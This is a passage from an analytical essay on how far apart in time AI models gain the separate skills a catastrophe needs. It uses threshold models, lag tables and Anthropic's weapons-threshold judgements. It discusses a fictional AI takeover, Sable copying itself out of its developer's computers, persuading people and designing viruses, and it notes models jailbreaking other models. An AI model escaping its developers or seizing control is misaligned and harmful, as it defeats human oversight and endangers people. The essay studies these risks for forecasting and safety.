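Thresholds are even harder to find, because they depend on the purpose as well as on the models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human baselines to the Rosetta Stone scale, so the scale shows when models match experts on particular sets of closed-ended tasks. But a real purpose may require much more than matching an expert's accuracy on such questions, or it may require less. To find h, researchers would need to have models of different strengths attempt the real task, or a close simulation of it, and record the strength at which success becomes common.

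METR expects real work to be harder than benchmarks, but it doesn't know whether the difference is a constant factor or a slower rate of progress. A constant factor would raise the threshold and, if progress is steady, delay the skill by a fixed time. A slower rate would mean a smaller value of *a*, and the delay would grow with the level the purpose requires.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step on Epoch AI's index, the scale for G, depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. This doesn't affect the dates on which models passed a given level, but it matters for forecasts, because progress that is steady on one scale may speed up or slow down on another. Epoch AI also notes that highly specialised models can score low on the index despite being very capable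 in their domain, so such a model could reach one threshold much earlier than its general level suggests.

Researchers could help estimate the uncertainty by collecting old predictions of when models would pass various benchmarks and comparing the errors. Errors in the same direction for every benchmark come from misjudging the overall pace. The spread that remains after subtracting this shared error estimates s × √(1 − r), the only input to the first formula besides the number of skills.

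### What shortens or lengthens the lag

An outcome that requires more skills usually has to wait longer, but each extra skill adds less than the one before. With a standard deviation of 3 years and the same expected date for every skill, the averages are:

| Required skills | Delay at r = 0 | Delay at r = 0.9 | Wait between the last two at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 years | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
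| 5 | 3.5 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 5.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

Requiring twenty skills instead of five makes the delay only 1.6 times as long. The wait between the last two skills gets shorter, because a longer list more often has another skill that arrives close to the last one. Someone who waits until only one skill is missing would therefore have less time before it arrives if the list is longer.

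These small increases apply only to skills with the same expected date. If we added a fourth skill to A, B and C, and it needed a general level of 200, it would delay the outcome by another 40 points, or 2.7 years. If either of two independent skills is enough, the outcome arrives with the earlier one, on average 1.7 years before their expected date, compared with 1.7 years after it if both are required.

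When skills grow at different rates, the lag depends on how high the thresholds are. If the purpose requires a level of 60 in all three skills instead of 50, skill A reaches it at a general level of 110, skill B at 130 and skill C at 200. At 15 points of general progress a year, the wait between the first and last skill grows from 4 to 6 years, because the slowest skill needs the most general progress to gain the same 10 points. METR likewise expects the date of full automation to depend on the rate of progress in the last skills, so it is important to identify those skills.

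The overall speed has already changed once by about as much as in the example. According to Epoch AI, its index for the best models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. At the earlier speed, the 50 points between skills B and C would take more than six years instead of 3.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This increase would cut the wait between a one-hour and an eight-hour time horizon from 19 months to 10.

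Faster progress shortens the lag only if the slowest skills speed up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

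Suppose the general level is now 70 and rises by 15 points a year. Skills A, B and C would arrive after 2.0, 2.7 and 6.0 years. If progress on all three were twice as fast, they would arrive after 1.0, 1.3 and 3.0 years, and the wait between the first and last would fall from 4 years to 2. If only A and B progressed twice as fast, the wait would grow to 5 years, because C would still take 6.

AI that can do AI research could speed up progress further, and how much this shortens the lag depends on when it arrives. Suppose models become good enough at research to double the speed of progress when G reaches 110. Skill C then arrives 1.7 years after skill B instead of 3.3. If they don't become good enough until G reaches 150, most of the wait has already passed, and the lag falls only to 3.0 years. A research skill that arrives early therefore shortens the wait for every later skill, unless progress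 in those skills depends on something that faster research can't supply.

The speed-up could also be much smaller than a doubling. Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that once AI mastered a set of research engineering tasks, algorithms would improve 5 to 60% faster than in 2024. Since he attributed half of AI progress to algorithms, overall progress would be about 3 to 30% faster, which would shorten the 3.3-year wait to between 2.6 and 3.2 years. He and Lifland expected a much larger effect from AI that could outperform the best programmers.

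If progress doubled in speed, the change would probably show up in benchmark scores before much of the remaining lag had passed. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect such a doubling within two to three months. But with the same method, it also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations without one, so a detection would need support from other evidence.

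## What the evidence implies for catastrophes that need several skills

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fictional AI called Sable takes over the world. To do this, it has to copy itself out of its developer's computers, persuade people, design viruses and do AI research. A model with only three of these skills could not carry out the same plan alone. How much warning people would get therefore depends partly on how far apart in time AI models gain these skills.

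### The argument for close arrival

Some critics think Sable gains its skills too suddenly, since language models have so far improved gradually. The usual reply is that gradual progress in general ability can abruptly change what a model can reliably do. A system that gained one IQ point a day would go fairly quickly from sometimes outwitting people to nearly always outwitting them.

Chess is a common example. Chess programs have gained about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. These numbers don't quite fit together. On the Elo scale, a player who leads by d points has an expected score of:

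expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A score of 90% requires a lead of 382 Elo points, so falling from 90% to 10% requires a swing of 763 points. At 50 points a year, that would take about 15 years. If a dangerous skill took that long to become reliable, people would have plenty of time to respond, but language models have improved much faster. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was of some use to programmers, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of their work.

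But each of these examples concerns a single skill. An AI could gain each of four skills abruptly, but years apart. The argument therefore also requires the premise that all the required skills depend on general intelligence and none has to be far above the level of the best people. A rise in general intelligence might then bring them all to their thresholds at about the same time.

The benchmark evidence partly supports this premise, since a model that is much better on one text test is usually better on the rest. But standard benchmarks don't measure skills such as escaping from a developer's computers, and even skills that correlate perfectly across models can need very different amounts of general progress. How hard a skill is for people is also a poor guide to when models will become good enough at it. Most people find using a computer easier than writing software, but models learned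 to do it later.

Abrupt arrival is more plausible for a whole plan than for one skill. Suppose a plan has four steps, each of which needs a different skill, and the system gets one attempt at each. If failures are independent, the plan's chance of success is the product of the four success rates:

| Success rate on each step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% on all four | 6% |
| 90% on all four | 66% |
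| 97% on all four | 89% |
| 99% on three, 5% on the fourth | 5% |
| 99% on three, 50% on the fourth | 49% |

When success rates on all the skills rise together from 50% to 90%, the plan goes from nearly always failing to succeeding two times in three. If one skill lags behind the others, the plan's chance of success closely follows the success rate on that skill.

A long lag gives people more time to prepare, but the last row shows that they then face a stronger system. By the time the late skill reaches 50%, the other three have had years to improve, so the plan works nearly eight times as often as when all four skills are at 50%. If AI research were the last skill to arrive, for example, models might by then be far more persuasive than they are now.

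People can use a lag only if they notice the skills that arrive first. Developers might not be testing for some dangerous skills. Models have become fairly good at jailbreaking other models (getting them to ignore their safety restrictions) without being explicitly trained to do it.

Even when people notice a skill, they may not know how to respond to it. Anthropic has a partial answer for biology and cybersecurity. It offers the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in both fields, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Persuasion would be harder to restrict this way, because customers want persuasive writing for many ordinary purposes.

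### The argument for lasting flaws

People who expect a longer wait point out that all complex software has bugs and all people have weaknesses. AI will probably have flaws too. Developers will fix the ones that affect the work they train a system to do, but others may remain. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, which did no harm to his chess. An AI could be excellent at its ordinary work and bad at something that a takeover requires.

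Tsiokos's small networks, which lost information that their game didn't require, show one way this could happen. But many weaknesses that once seemed typical of language models have disappeared, so it would be unwise to count on any particular flaw lasting. The argument still holds if any one of the required skills has a serious flaw. If each of eight skills had an independent 20% chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one would be 83%. That chance would be lower if general progress tended to remove the flaws together.

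Sceptics also doubt that intelligence alone is enough to plan a takeover. Nobody, however clever, could reliably guess a stranger's computer password on the first try from a log of their chats, because the log doesn't contain enough information. Inventing a powerful new technology would probably also take experiments, since simulations of complicated molecules are only approximate. Experiments take time, often fail and can attract attention. Experimental work may therefore well be the last skill to arrive, and faster AI research might do little to speed it up.

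Sceptics also argue that early failures would make later attempts harder. If an AI with only some of the required skills tried to take over and failed, governments would probably respond with tighter security, closer monitoring and new laws. One objection is that developers would go on to build a more capable AI, but sceptics answer that the difficulty of a takeover could rise faster than AI's capabilities.

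In the earlier example of the threshold model, skill C was 15 points short of its threshold when skill A reached its own. Skill C gained 3.75 points a year, so it reached its threshold four years later. If people raised that threshold by 2 points a year during the wait, skill C would take 8.6 years to reach it. If they raised it by 3.75 points a year or more, skill C would never reach it.

When skills arrive close together, people have less warning, and the same effort achieves much less. When skill A arrived, skill B was only 5 points below its threshold and was gaining 7.5 points a year, so raising that threshold by 2 points a year would delay skill B by only about three months.

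Some sceptics expect the best AI to consist of specialised systems with another system managing them. A swimmer, a cyclist and a runner competing as a relay team would easily beat the best triathlete, and specialised AI systems might have a similar advantage over a single general one. Each system's capabilities would then remain very uneven.

But specialisation doesn't necessarily delay a catastrophe. If one model scores 90 in coding and 20 in chemistry, and another scores the reverse, a team of both has 90 in each. The catastrophe becomes possible once every required skill exists in at least one available system, provided that something can coordinate the team. The need for coordination may also give people an extra way to intervene, since they could replace the managing system if it misbehaved.

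### Whether AI will specialise as people do

Although nobody sets out to train an AI to take over the world, companies want AI that can plan strategy, influence people, control physical systems, handle cybersecurity, research new technologies, do engineering, run large organisations and communicate with people and other AI systems. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of humanity than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Developers might therefore have commercial reasons to fix the flaws that would prevent a takeover.

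This overlap is probably large for planning, research and cybersecurity. It is smaller for skills that only a takeover requires, such as working for a long time against people trying to stop the system. Commercial training also rewards success at ordinary work, where an AI can ask people for help with the parts it can't do.

One reply is that people also learn these eight skills, yet nobody is among the best at all of them. Human abilities are correlated too, but the chance that one person outperforms 99.9% of workers in all eight areas is supposedly extremely low.

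That chance depends heavily on the correlation. We can calculate it by assuming that ability in each area is normally distributed and that every pair of areas has the same correlation:

| Correlation between areas | Chance of being in the top 0.1% in all eight | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10²⁴ | practically none |
| 0.2 | 1 in 500 billion | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 6 million | 1,400 |
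| 0.9 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 million |

Scores on human ability tests correlate at about 0.5, which would imply more than a thousand such people. There are probably far fewer, because professional skill takes practice as well as ability. Someone who spends 20 years learning to run a company can't spend the same 20 years becoming a leading engineer.

AI developers don't face this limit in the same form, because they can train one model on many subjects at once and run many copies of it. They face some trade-offs, since training budgets are finite and training on one task can make a model worse at others, as Liu and colleagues found for AI agents. But the fact that no person is best at everything is weak evidence that no AI will be.

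GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas an adult usually improves in one or a few areas from year to year. A sceptic could compare GPT-4's gains to those of a child growing from 10 to 20, when nearly all abilities improve, and predict that models will specialise later. The strong correlations that Zhu found in July 2026 give little support to that prediction so far, though the very best models could be specialising.

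Sceptics can accept that a general-purpose AI might one day surpass every human in all eight areas. Their stronger claim is that no single AI will also surpass all other AIs, and that taking control of the world would require this. The threshold would then depend on what other AI systems can do. If defenders have AI that is about as good as an attacker's, general progress raises the threshold along with the attacker's skills. How long the attacker takes to reach it depends on whether each step of progress helps attackers or defenders more. The earlier lag formulas don't apply here because they assume fixed thresholds.

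It is also uncertain which skills a takeover requires. When chess computers first beat the best grandmasters, people probably still had better intuition about positions. Go programs that could beat the best players could still lose to much weaker players who knew about a particular weakness. In both games, the programs' other strengths were enough to beat champions without a skill that had seemed essential. An AI's lack of a skill is therefore reassuring only if the AI couldn't take over without it.

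Some workarounds are simple. For example, a change of setup removed most of GPT-6 Astra's remaining weakness on ARC-AGI-3. A skill that seems missing in one setup may be available in another, so the lag may be shorter than it appears from tests.

### Jagged systems and the general floor

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but don't speak for the company, find jaggedness both reassuring and concerning. A highly jagged system may be unable to carry out complex plans across several domains on its own. Because it would depend on people to fill the gaps, it is arguably less likely to escape human control than an equally strong system with even capabilities.

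Uneven AI capabilities are much less reassuring about misuse than about an AI acting alone, because a malicious user would willingly supply skills that the AI lacks. The risk of misuse therefore depends on the combined skills of the AI and its user, who might already have the last skill that the AI would need to act alone.

Morris and colleagues also warn about systems that have superhuman ability in a narrow domain but too little common sense to operate safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Some serious harms may need fewer skills than a takeover. For example, if AI suddenly became very good at finding software vulnerabilities, attackers could compromise power grids or banks before defences improved.

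They recommend tracking a model's floor, the level it reaches across all skills, as well as its peaks. Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover dangerous peaks, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A rising floor may mean that a model is gaining the broad ability needed for complex plans, and may make new dangerous peaks more likely.

A model's profile can become less even as its floor rises. Suppose its uncapped z-scores on three skills rise from 1, 1 and 1 to 2, 3 and 5. The floor doubles, but the jaggedness index rises from 0 to 1.25. Someone who watched only the index might conclude that the model had become less able to carry out plans across domains, although it had improved at all three skills.

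The floor also depends on which skills are listed. On the ten human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-5's floor was zero because it couldn't store new long-term memories. This is reassuring only for plans that need such memory and can't use written notes instead. For a particular catastrophe, the relevant floor is the lowest level among the skills it requires, with each skill measured against its own threshold. Morris and colleagues have no data on how either measure relates to real harm, and they call for research on this.

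### When Anthropic's models reached its thresholds

Developers' safety tests give a partial record of when models gain dangerous skills. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The policy has a separate threshold for automating AI research.

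Anthropic first came close to the lower level in 2025. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model could help with weapons enough to require stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, and it released the model with those safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping that later model at ASL-3 was "a non-trivial decision".

Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 in early 2026, according to *Section 2* of a third-party summary of its system card. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but according to *Section 1*, it did so because of the model's cyber capabilities, and its scaling policy did not require the restriction.

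Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, puts the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. The company found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Two system cards followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same two judgements, the second "with some uncertainty". It also rates the model well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers in AI research. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again placed a model between CB-1 and CB-2. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic found no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of development, and no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

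METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic considers METR's findings consistent with its own, but METR did not set out to verify whether the model had reached any particular threshold.

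In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's strongest models have therefore been between the two weapons thresholds since early 2026.

### Why these dates do not measure the lag

The biology and AI research thresholds differ in severity. CB-1 requires a model to help a person with basic training, while the AI research judgements concern replacing experts or doubling a leading company's pace of development. Comparing when models reach these thresholds therefore doesn't establish that capability in biology arrived first, or that capability in AI research lags behind it by at least several months.

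Even two skills at equal levels would seem to arrive at different times if their thresholds differed. Suppose a model's levels in biology and AI research are always equal and rise by 20 points a year. If one threshold is 40 and the other is 80, the model will cross them two years apart. CB-1 and CB-2 are a real example, since both concern weapons and differ mainly in how much ability they require.

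The judgements also rest on different standards of evidence. Anthropic added safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, whereas it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities. A date based on the first kind of judgement marks when Anthropic could no longer rule out a skill, which could be well before a model had the skill.

The thresholds for AI research and novel weapons have also changed, according to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), so judgements from before and after August may refer to different levels of ability. The version of the scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in February also puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk.

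For some skills, the tests can't yet give a date. In a simulated covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Persuasion is one of the skills in the Sable story, so the comparison is missing an important part.

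Testing for CB-2 is difficult for a different reason. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the testing depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. These are hard to repeat on every new model, and without repeated tests nobody can estimate how fast the skill is improving.

To make the dates comparable, researchers would have to set every threshold for the same specific outcome before testing successive models. Publishing all the details could help someone cause the harm, so developers and governments might have to do some of this work in private.

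Even then, a model could gain the last skill between one test and the next. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's biology tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. The company's *Risk Report* says its assessment of misaligned AI has a similar limitation, because relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
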